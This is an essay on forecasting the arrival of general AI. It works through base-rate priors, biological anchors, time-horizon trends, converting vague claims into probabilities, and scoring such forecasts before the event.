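The question is still useful for checking an informal view. If a practitioner can give a list and the list holds up, their sense of how far away general AI is deserves some weight. The White House committee did not give such a list.

Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of general AI itself would make it socially acceptable to worry about general AI. Grace (2021) examines this social argument, which is independent of the argument about distance.

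### The reply to Yudkowsky

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, accepted much of Yudkowsky's conclusion but thought the historical cases weaker than they looked. The evidence for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908. He might have misremembered or embellished the remark, or made it only to complain after a bad day. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when colleagues asked what he meant, he said "ten percent". A well-calibrated forecaster could have given the same answer.

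Aird also objected to how writers choose their examples. Someone looking for embarrassing forecasts by experts can find four even if experts are usually right. The four cases show that a confident expert can be badly mistaken, but not how often this happens.

Another reply doesn't depend on the history. A reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong compared the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of rolls still to come is 20 before the first roll, and it is still 20 just before the roll that shows the 1. Experts who say "about twenty years" every year until general AI arrives might therefore be reasoning well, because an estimate that never shrinks can be right when they don't know when it will come.

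If we accept the comparison, Yudkowsky has removed a reason to think general AI is far away without giving one to think it is near. But when the expected wait for a 1 is 20 rolls, the chance of rolling it is 5% on the next roll, slightly over 50% within 14 rolls, and 64% within 20. A researcher in this position can honestly say "twenty years on average" but not "at least twenty years". The reply is a defense of people who spread their probability over many dates, not of the committee's flat "will not".

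The comparison isn't exact, because a die gives no sign that a 1 is coming, while AI researchers can watch systems improve. Some do change their minds, as Yoshua Bengio did. A researcher's sense of how far away general AI is contains some information if it responds to progress, although it may respond late.

### Past over-optimism

Sceptics often point out that AI researchers have promised too much before. Bouchard, for example, cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would take over radiology within five years. Sceptics infer that forecasters who have tended to predict advances too early are probably doing so again.

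That is a good reason to doubt a particular forecaster or method, but it doesn't support a particular date. Failed predictions accumulate for any technology that people want badly, until the year it arrives. Pessimists can also build up an undeservedly good record. If experts say every year for sixty years that a technology is at least twenty years away, and it arrives at the end of the sixtieth year, they were right for about the first forty years without ever knowing anything about the date.

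Muehlhauser, whom Aird quotes, noticed that people list successes to argue that long-range forecasting works and failures to argue that it doesn't. A fairer test needs a full set of forecasts. The quantifiable part of the sceptics' case is that people have tried to build general AI for about seventy years without succeeding.

### Base rates

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much that fact should count. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, meaning programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The person hears nothing about what existing systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give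 to AGI in the years ahead.

The model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a guess of 1/*k* for the first year and lowers that estimate after every failure. In Davidson's preferred version, the estimated chance for the next year after *m* failed years is 1/(*k* + *m*).

Take *k* = 300 and count the 70 years from 1956 to 2025. The chance for 2026 is 1/370, so the chance of failure is 369/370. If 2026 fails, the chance of failure in 2027 is 370/371, and so on. To find the chance that all ten years to 2035 fail, one multiplies the fractions:

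369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels, so the chance of success is 10/379, or 2.6%. In general, the chance of success within the next *n* years is *n*/(*k* + *m* + *n* − 1).

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

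The first row uses Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating a probability with no prior knowledge. Davidson rejected it because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He favoured first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate.

With *k* = 300, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a fall of less than a fifth. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade must therefore have thought so from the beginning or have other evidence. Bouchard's figure of less than 0.1% over seven years would require a first-year chance of about 1 in 6,900 or lower, and Davidson thought anything below 1 in 3,000 was hard to justify. Nearly all of Bouchard's confidence must therefore come from the argument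 about missing abilities.

For the White House forecast, which followed 60 years of failure and looked 20 years ahead, the formula gives a base rate of 5.3% if *k* = 300 and 11.2% if *k* = 100. Both figures fit the cover letter's "very unlikely", but they don't justify the main text's "will not". Karnofsky's 10% for his broader event falls between them.

The weak point is the choice of *k*. Davidson looked for comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11, with a median completion time of 75 years, which would suggest a *k* of about 76. Other comparisons suggested much lower chances, and he called all these arguments "fairly weak". One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model, objected that there was no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate,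 and called the framework useless. Davidson had partly dealt with this by setting *k* from the chance of success over a longer period, such as the first 20 years. It then makes no difference whether a trial is a month or a year, but the forecaster still has to choose that chance.

It is also unclear whether to count calendar years or some measure of effort, since a year in the 2020s contains far more research than one in the 1960s. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years, and 15% when he counted the computation used to train systems. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%, and he weighted the different approaches by intuition.

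A constant yearly chance of success looks wrong for a project that needs several discoveries in sequence. Davidson also built models with sequential steps. They gave much lower chances than his main model in the early years but came within a factor of two of it after a few decades, because by then someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one.

The isolated forecaster in Davidson's model knows nothing about AI systems such as GPT-5. Davidson said that the model left out what many people consider the most important evidence, namely how close general AI is and how fast the field is moving. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term figures too high, because AI systems were so limited then. A reader in late 2026 could reasonably think it makes them too low. The 2.6% is a starting point, and direct evidence about AI systems should change it.

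### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that tried to measure the remaining distance in computation. She took the human brain as an existing example of general intelligence and asked how much computing it would take to train a machine to do comparable work. In outline, the method has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs each second.
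2. Use biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. At the other extreme is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Anchors in the middle assume a neural network about as large as a brain and estimate the training it would need.
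3. Give each anchor a weight, which turns the separate estimates into one probability distribution.
4. Forecast how fast hardware gets cheaper, how fast algorithms get more efficient and how much developers will spend.
5. For each year, find the probability that the largest affordable training run is big enough.

Cotra's median was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said she used the date when the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI because it is concrete enough to have a median. She said there were reasons to expect transformative AI before that date and reasons to expect it after.

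A simplified calculation shows where the date comes from. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Before adjustments, the childhood anchor is about 10²⁴ operations and the evolution anchor about 10⁴¹. The table adds an invented middle value and two invented growth rates for effective computation, which combines more hardware with better algorithms.

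| Operations required | Date if effective computation doubles every year | Date if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2023 | 2022 |
| 10³³ | 2053 | 2037 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2080 | 2050 |

The choice of anchor moves the date by decades, and the weights on the anchors are judgement calls. The growth rate has almost as much effect. In the middle row, halving the doubling time brings the date forward by about 16 years.

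In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, because AI that could automate AI research might soon lead to the other capabilities she had required. She also found it more plausible that developers could train such a system on short tasks, which takes less computation, and AI had progressed faster than she expected. Because the lower bar changes the event being forecast, the ten-year shift doesn't only reflect faster progress.

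The new figures imply an odd drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI after 2040. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, it has a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten. A forecaster could defend the drop by expecting the growth in spending to end around then, but a drop like this is worth asking about when someone offers a few round numbers.

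Yudkowsky objected to the method in 2021, arguing that evolution and brains use computation so differently from engineers that their totals are almost no guide to how much a machine will need. A reader of Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) pointed out that the estimates may fail if general AI requires another breakthrough as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In that case, the computation might become affordable years before anyone knew how to use it properly.

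Astral Codex Ten returned to the subject in February 2026 and judged that Cotra's premises had been "impressively correct" but her conclusion "twenty years too late". That verdict compares her forecast with newer forecasts, because general AI hasn't arrived. A system trained with as much computation as an anchor specifies would be evidence against that anchor if it still lacked the expected abilities. The unadjusted childhood anchor has failed this test, since developers have trained many models with more than 10²⁴ operations without producing those abilities. The evolution anchor is so high that no one will be able to test it for a long time.

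### Extending the time-horizon trend

Time horizons avoid the comparison with biology. To measure them, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve to how a system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time.

This length has grown roughly exponentially. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month of 167 hours would take about 3.8 doublings, since 167/12 ≈ 13.9 ≈ 2^3.8.

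| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months (mid-2028) | 52 months (mid-2030) |

Each input to the calculation is open to dispute. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a working month is about ten times longer than the longest task it can measure reliably. The 50% success rate is also low for real work, since few employers would keep someone who failed at half their projects. If a system's horizon at an acceptable success rate were a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, reaching a working month would take another 2.3 doublings, which would add 9 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

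The doubling time may change. Lifland and colleagues report strong disagreement about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as AI developers use more computation and better algorithms, and the answer can change the forecast a lot. Growth could also slow if spending slowed. A trend forecaster should therefore say in advance what would count as a break in the trend, such as two reliable measurements a year apart that show less than one doubling.

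### From long tasks to general AI

If the trend holds and an AI system completes half of METR's month-long software tasks in May 2027, that measurement would not show whether the system is general AI or is about to lead to it.

One argument that it does lead there is that few jobs contain a single task longer than a month, and a system that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them for 167 hours probably has abilities that are useful far beyond software. The argument against is that test tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to mark the result, while much office work depends on knowing colleagues, remembering last year's decisions and finding out what the client really wants. The quantitative forecast therefore still depends on the dispute about missing abilities.

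Lifland and colleagues had trouble with an easier version of the problem, forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This version is easier because it concerns only programming, the kind of work METR mostly tests. Yet they could not say which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

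They now prefer a different measure, coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies work. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This measure has a clearer endpoint than a time horizon does, but its starting point is no clearer. METR's study found an uplift of at most 1.2, while Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the wait for an Automated Coder, which would automate only one occupation, is 33 months from 1.2 and 13 months from 4.

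The last step, from month-long horizons to general AI, can matter more than the whole trend. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that a system will have a month-long horizon by the end of 2028. One thinks such a system would be general AI with 80% probability, and the other says 10%. If neither sees any other way for general AI to arrive by then, their forecasts are 72% and 9%. They agree about every measurement and differ only in their informal judgement of whether the system would be general AI, which the measurements can't settle.

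The trend can also be used less ambitiously, to decide when to reconsider a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who plan for a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own. This can be done without knowing which time horizon equals general AI, as long as the tests are good. The same researchers warn that leading tests often stop distinguishing between systems within two years of release, because the best systems already score near the top.

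The table lists what usually goes wrong with each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Inference | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing abilities | AI lacks something essential, so general AI is far off | Nothing shows how long the ability will take |
| Breakthroughs still to come | Multiply their number by the usual gap | The number is a guess, and the average wait becomes a minimum |
| Practitioners' sense of distance | It feels decades away, so it is | It may feel the same until shortly before the end |
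| Past over-optimism | Earlier forecasts came too soon, so this one does too | Failed forecasts pile up before any invention, however near |
| Base rates | Long failure means a low yearly chance | The starting chance decides the result, and current progress is left out |
| Compute anchors | General AI arrives when enough computation is affordable | The required amount is uncertain by many powers of ten |
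| Time horizons | The trend continues until AI can do long projects | No known horizon corresponds to general AI |

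## Putting a view into numbers and scoring it before general AI arrives

None of the evidence in the previous section fixes a date for general AI, but people who weigh it still find some dates more likely than others. Turning such a view into numbers takes five steps:

1. Fix the event.
2. State any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown of AI development.
3. Choose the dates by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.
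4. Work out the yearly chances that those dates imply, and change the dates if the chances look wrong.
5. Leave some probability for "never".

Whoever stated a view is the best person to put it into numbers. Nobody can now ask the White House committee of 2016 what it meant, so someone else has to do that for its sentence.

### Fixing the event and the condition

The committee required general AI to match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, but a forecaster also needs to specify which person and who judges whether the AI matches them. One workable definition is a single AI system that, in the opinion of most members of a named panel, does any cognitive task at least as well as a typical person trained for it. Committee members might have preferred other additions, and stricter ones would have led to later forecast dates.

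A precisely defined event can still be the wrong one to forecast. In 2024 a Metaculus question on whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040 stood at 96% among more than 1,300 forecasters. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy, because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

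Many forecasters also assume, without writing it down, that the world will carry on roughly as before. A major war or a treaty against large training runs could delay general AI by years. Forecasters should state such conditions in advance, because they could excuse any failed forecast by adding a condition afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 60% chance by 2036 if nobody deliberately slows development, and 20% if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance, her overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. She could honestly report either 60% or 50%, but the 60% forecast assumes no slowdown. If a slowdown happens, that forecast can't be scored, but the 50% forecast still can.

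A forecast can also affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which began as an observation and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed forecast of general AI by 2030 might attract investment that brings the date forward, or it might alarm governments into passing rules that delay it, in which case the forecaster would look wrong partly because people believed the forecast.

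The committee stated no condition, so the numbers below have none.

### Choosing the dates

People who have never given a probability can find their dates by comparing bets. Suppose someone can win a prize by betting either that general AI will arrive by 2040 or that he will draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. If he prefers to bet on the ball, his 10% date is after 2040. The year is then changed until he has no preference, and that year is his 10% date. Five red balls give the median in the same way, and nine give the 90% date. The median is best left until last, because people who start with a central date often put the other two too close to it.

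Some informal views contain two forecasts. A speaker who says "decades away, unless today's methods turn out to be enough" might give a 25% chance that they are enough. Suppose he also gives an 80% chance of general AI by 2036 if they are and 8% if they aren't. His overall chance by 2036 is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 8% = 26%. That may surprise him, because "decades away" described only the case he thought more likely.

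The committee gave no numbers, so the table illustrates each reading of "at least decades" with one set of numbers, as if someone had written them in October 2016.

| | Strict reading (lower bound) | Loose reading (central estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2026 | 2% | 5% |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 2.5% | 7% |
| Chance by the end of 2036 | 5% | 20% |
| 10% date | 2042 | 2030 |
| 50% date (median) | 2066 | 2050 |
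| 90% date | 2250 | 2130 |
| Never | 5% | 5% |

Both readings fit the cover letter's judgment that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years. The late 90% dates allow for the view of the experts mentioned in the committee's footnote, who thought general AI was centuries away.

### Checking the yearly chances

The yearly chance is the probability that general AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. If the chance that it still hasn't arrived falls from *a* to *b* over *n* years, the average yearly chance is 1 − (*b*/*a*)^(1/*n*). In the strict reading, the chance that it still hasn't arrived falls from 95% at the end of 2036 to 50% at the end of 2066, so the average yearly chance over those 30 years is 1 − (0.50/0.95)^(1/30), or about 2.1%.

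| Period | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2026 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2027–2036 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 2037 to the median | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| The median to the 90% date | 0.9% | 2.0% |

In the strict reading, the yearly chance becomes about seven times as high after 2036. Someone who holds this view needs a reason for the rise, such as expecting enough computation to become affordable around then. If the average yearly chance of the first 20 years continued indefinitely, the median would be about 2286.

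Davidson's base-rate formula, with his central starting chance, gives almost the same figure for the 20 years after 2016 as the strict reading does. But its median is about 2375, because its yearly chance falls with every failure. A person who agrees with the 5% and also expects general AI by the 2060s therefore needs evidence beyond the long record of failure. The lower bound and the median need separate support, though this check doesn't show that the strict reading is wrong.

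The yearly chance falls again after the median in both readings. That is reasonable if "never" has some probability, because each year without general AI makes "never" more likely. Under the strict reading, "never" has a 5% probability in 2016. If general AI hasn't arrived by 2066, that probability should have risen to 10%, because the original 5% is a tenth of the remaining 50%. If general AI still hasn't arrived by 2250, the probability should be 50%.

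"Never" covers the possibility that general AI can't exist, but also that people might ban it permanently, lose interest, or die out first. A conversion that left out "never" would add the claim that general AI will eventually come, which the committee didn't make. Someone who gives "never" more than 10% has no 90% date and should write "none". Similarly, LEAP's experts have no 90% date before 2100, since they put the chance for the whole century at 80%.

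### The objection of false precision

A sceptic could reasonably call numbers such as "2.5% by 2028" false precision. These numbers are invented, and some critics think those experts give for their own views aren't much better.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case, though it concerns forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic activity, but they don't want governments to base policy on them. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among drivers in the same city. Another is to combine records with a reliable physical model, as scientists do when they use smaller impacts to calculate the risk from a large asteroid. A forecaster who can do neither has to offer a personal judgement and hope the sceptic trusts it.

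They argue that extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past and that no reliable theory covers it, so the published probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI specialists still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

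Readers may not gain much from the numbers either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15% was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They complain that experts put numbers on vague fears, and that officials then take only a vague fear from the numbers.

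Some of this applies to the arrival of general AI. Davidson had such trouble choosing a starting chance because there is no good set of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the assumptions behind brain-based estimates of computation far shakier than those behind asteroid models. But they consider forecasting when AI will reach particular milestones "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasting extinction, as long as the milestone is clear. They also demand justification most strongly when a government wants to restrict people's freedom, while a student choosing a career doesn't have to justify her probabilities to the public.

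A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI development would be a mistake.

Sarma and colleagues object mainly to how people use the numbers. Language models mostly drafted their review, and the researchers checked and revised it. It rates predictions of specific dates among the least robust signals about general AI, far below trends in computation and investment. It advises governments to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Governments could prepare for an early arrival of general AI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

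In practice, this means separating measures that are useful whenever general AI arrives, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, from those that make sense only if it arrives early or only if it arrives late. The review also recommends conditional questions, such as how the forecast for an event would change if a government invested more or signed a treaty. An official who hears only that the event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether she could change that.

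This is good advice, but planners still need rough probabilities. Sarma and colleagues concede that the fear of being unprepared, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. A planner with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for the arrival of general AI by 2036. Calling that scenario "plausible" isn't enough to set the amount, because in 2016 the strict reading would have supported a small reserve and the loose reading, at one chance in five, a much larger one.

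### What happens when people round their forecasts

If the detail in a forecast is meaningless, removing it should not make the forecast less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

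The researchers calculated the Brier scores, rounded every forecast to the middle of a wide band, and recalculated the scores. With two bands, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, which conveys about as much information as an analyst writing "we judge that" something will happen. Three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".

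| Forecasters | Average increase in error with two bands | With three bands | With seven equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with and a few questions pulled up the average. Their median increases in error were 142%, 55% and 10%. For the whole group, very wide bands caused most of the loss in accuracy. The 2% average loss from seven equal bands was not statistically significant, although the median loss was.

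Rounding can remove the difference between the two readings of the White House sentence. One implies a 5% chance of general AI by 2036, and the other implies 20%. With two bands, both round to 25%, and with three, both round to about 17%. With seven, they round to about 7% and 21%, so the difference remains.

About half of the volunteers' forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%. Education and numeracy only weakly predicted how finely a person could usefully divide the probability scale, but an hour of training in probability and working in a team both helped.

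The study's short time horizon is an important limit when applying it to general AI. On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't show how much precision helps over several years. The White House cover letter looked ahead 20 years, almost a hundred times as far. The tournament also collected only numerical forecasts, which the researchers rounded to imitate forecasts made in words.

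The study is therefore good evidence that personal judgements about complicated affairs can sometimes support numerical probabilities, but it doesn't show that forecasts of general AI deserve the same trust. A sensible compromise is to use round numbers, give numbers for more than one reading where the wording is ambiguous, and say, as Karnofsky did, how much the numbers might change with further study.

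### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For one yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0, the worst is 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. If he had lost it, the forecast would have scored (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. He was still president then, so it scored (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

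The logarithmic score is ln(*q*), the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if that probability was 100% and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The Assad forecast gave him a 40% chance of staying in office. He stayed, so its score is ln(0.4) = −0.92. If he had left, the score would have been ln(0.6) = −0.51.

The two scores differ most for confident mistakes. The table shows the scores of forecasters who gave small probabilities to an event that then happened.

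| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | Minus infinity |

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores hardly worse than one who gave it 1% under the Brier score, but much worse under the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, no later success can make up for giving 0% to an event that happens. In the Good Judgment data, 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, so Friedman and colleagues changed them to 1% and 99% before taking logarithms.

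Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Over many rolls, someone who says 17% averages a logarithmic score of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for someone who says 5% and −0.50 for someone who says 30%. A score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome would be improper, because the forecaster would do best by always saying that a six had no chance.

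### Scoring a forecast while the event is still open

Medical researchers often have to judge survival forecasts before they know every outcome. When a study ends, some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long. They can still score a forecast by the probability it gave to surviving until the end of the study. A forecast of when general AI arrives can be scored the same way, by the probability it gave to general AI not having arrived by now.

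The choice of score matters because an improper score can rank a true forecast below a false one. *Survival regression with proper scoring rules and monotonic neural networks* proves that the logarithmic score remains proper for such unfinished data, while several popular alternatives, including a Brier score averaged over time, do not. The logarithmic score is easy to justify for general AI because every forecast has the same cut-off date. "Not by the end of 2026" is therefore one more possible outcome, alongside arrival in 2017, 2018 and so on, and each forecaster gave it a probability.

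The strict reading serves here as the cautious forecast. It can be compared with an invented bold forecast from 2016, which gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 60% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2036. If general AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the cautious forecast gave that outcome 98% and the bold one gave it 50%, a ratio of about 2 to 1 in favour of the cautious forecast.

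| Outcome | Probability in the cautious forecast | Probability in the bold forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2026 | 98% | 50% | 2 to 1 for the cautious forecast |
| No arrival by the end of 2028 | 97.5% | 40% | 2.4 to 1 for the cautious forecast |
| No arrival by the end of 2036 | 95% | 20% | 4.8 to 1 for the cautious forecast |
| Arrival in 2027 or 2028 | 0.5% | 10% | 20 to 1 for the bold forecast |

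Someone who found the two forecasts equally credible in 2016 should, after ten years without general AI, give the cautious one a 66% chance of being the better guide. If general AI then arrived in 2027 or 2028, they should give the bold one a 95% chance, or odds of about 20 to 1. Those odds already account for the ten years in which the cautious forecast was ahead, so subtracting that lead would count it twice.

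Ten years of waiting produces odds of only 2 to 1 because the bold forecaster gave a 50% chance to no arrival by the end of 2026, and even a completely certain forecaster could have given it only twice as much. Confident sceptics gain a little with each year that passes without general AI and lose a great deal if it arrives early. This is fair to them because, if they are right that early arrival is very unlikely, they will probably never take the loss.

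The Brier score can be misleading here. On the question of arrival by the end of 2026, the cautious forecast would score 0.0004 and the bold one 0.25. The bold forecast's score is 625 times as large, but Brier scores are squared errors, and their ratio doesn't measure how much more credible one forecaster has become.

A score at the end of 2026 also doesn't depend on how a forecaster spread the remaining probability over later years. Two people who both gave 98% to no arrival by then get the same score, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other of 2300. Scores after the first ten years also barely distinguish the two readings of the White House sentence, because the probability of no arrival was 98% under the strict reading and 95% under the loose one, a ratio of 1.03 to 1.

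Very small probabilities are even harder to test. Bouchard gave general AI well under a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio favoring a 0.1% forecast over a 1% forecast will be only about 1.01 to 1.

Scoring many other questions wouldn't help much, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

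### What milestones add

Forecasters can settle disagreements sooner if they are about things that will happen before general AI. For example, they could each estimate the probability that an AI system will complete half of a specified set of month-long software projects by the end of 2027. Suppose Marta, the invented forecaster from the first section, says 60%, and her colleague Tom says 20%. If a system does it, the result favours Marta by 3 to 1. If none does, it favours Tom by 2 to 1, since he gave that outcome 80% and she gave it 40%. Either result gives more information than another year without general AI would.

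Both should also say in advance how the result would change their forecasts of general AI. Marta's table gives general AI a 70% chance by the end of 2036. She might raise that to 80% if the milestone happens and lower it to 55% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent with her 70%, because 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%. If she had said 80% and 70%, her overall figure should have been 76%, so she would have had to change at least one of her numbers.

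Tom might say that his forecast would be the same either way, because he thinks general AI depends on learning a new job from a few examples, which the software projects don't test. That is consistent, but it means the milestone can test only his view of software, so he should name another that can test his view of general AI.

A system can also reach a milestone without having the ability the milestone is meant to show. Sarma and colleagues cite research on MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When researchers removed one of the answer options, GPT-4 correctly guessed it 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training. They also report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't learn this until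 the day OpenAI announced its results.

Milestones from ordinary work are harder to measure but often more relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how people do their jobs with and without AI, or forecasting economic effects directly. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. They think people with long timelines should reconsider their assumptions if that share passes 50%. But AI companies hold the best data on this, and they have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

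Several milestones may not be independent tests. If Marta beat Tom by 3 to 1 on each of five unrelated questions, the combined odds would be 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If all five were software tests, one surprise about software could decide them all, and the fair odds might be only a little better than 3 to 1.

Reciprocal scoring, another way to score long-range forecasts early, rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. For general AI, it could reward agreement more than knowledge, because once a group has published its median, the easiest way to predict the next group's answers is to stay close to that number.

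### Why short-term skill may not carry over

A forecaster who has scored well on many milestones has shown some skill. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a record is evidence about the next milestones. It is weaker evidence about the date of general AI.

Short-term questions may not show which forecasters are assuming the wrong growth rate, because small errors in a rate compound over time. METR's time horizon has doubled every four to seven months, depending on the estimate. Over 76 days, the average lead time in the Good Judgment data, the horizons predicted by a forecaster who assumed four months and one who assumed seven would differ by only about 20%. Over ten years, they would differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

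Forecasters can also get excellent scores on short-term questions by expecting little to change. In any three-month period, most presidents stay in office and most countries don't start a war. General AI would be a large change from everything before it, and forecasting such a change may take a different skill.

Forecasters can also improve with practice. A person who answers a hundred short questions a year finds out each time whether her probability was too high or too low, and can adjust. Nobody has had that feedback on general AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on whether a system will exceed a given test score by a given year may be poorly calibrated on a vague question decades ahead. They add that AI researchers know the subject but aren't necessarily good forecasters, that superforecasters have the opposite problem, and that there is no evidence on how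 to weight the two groups.

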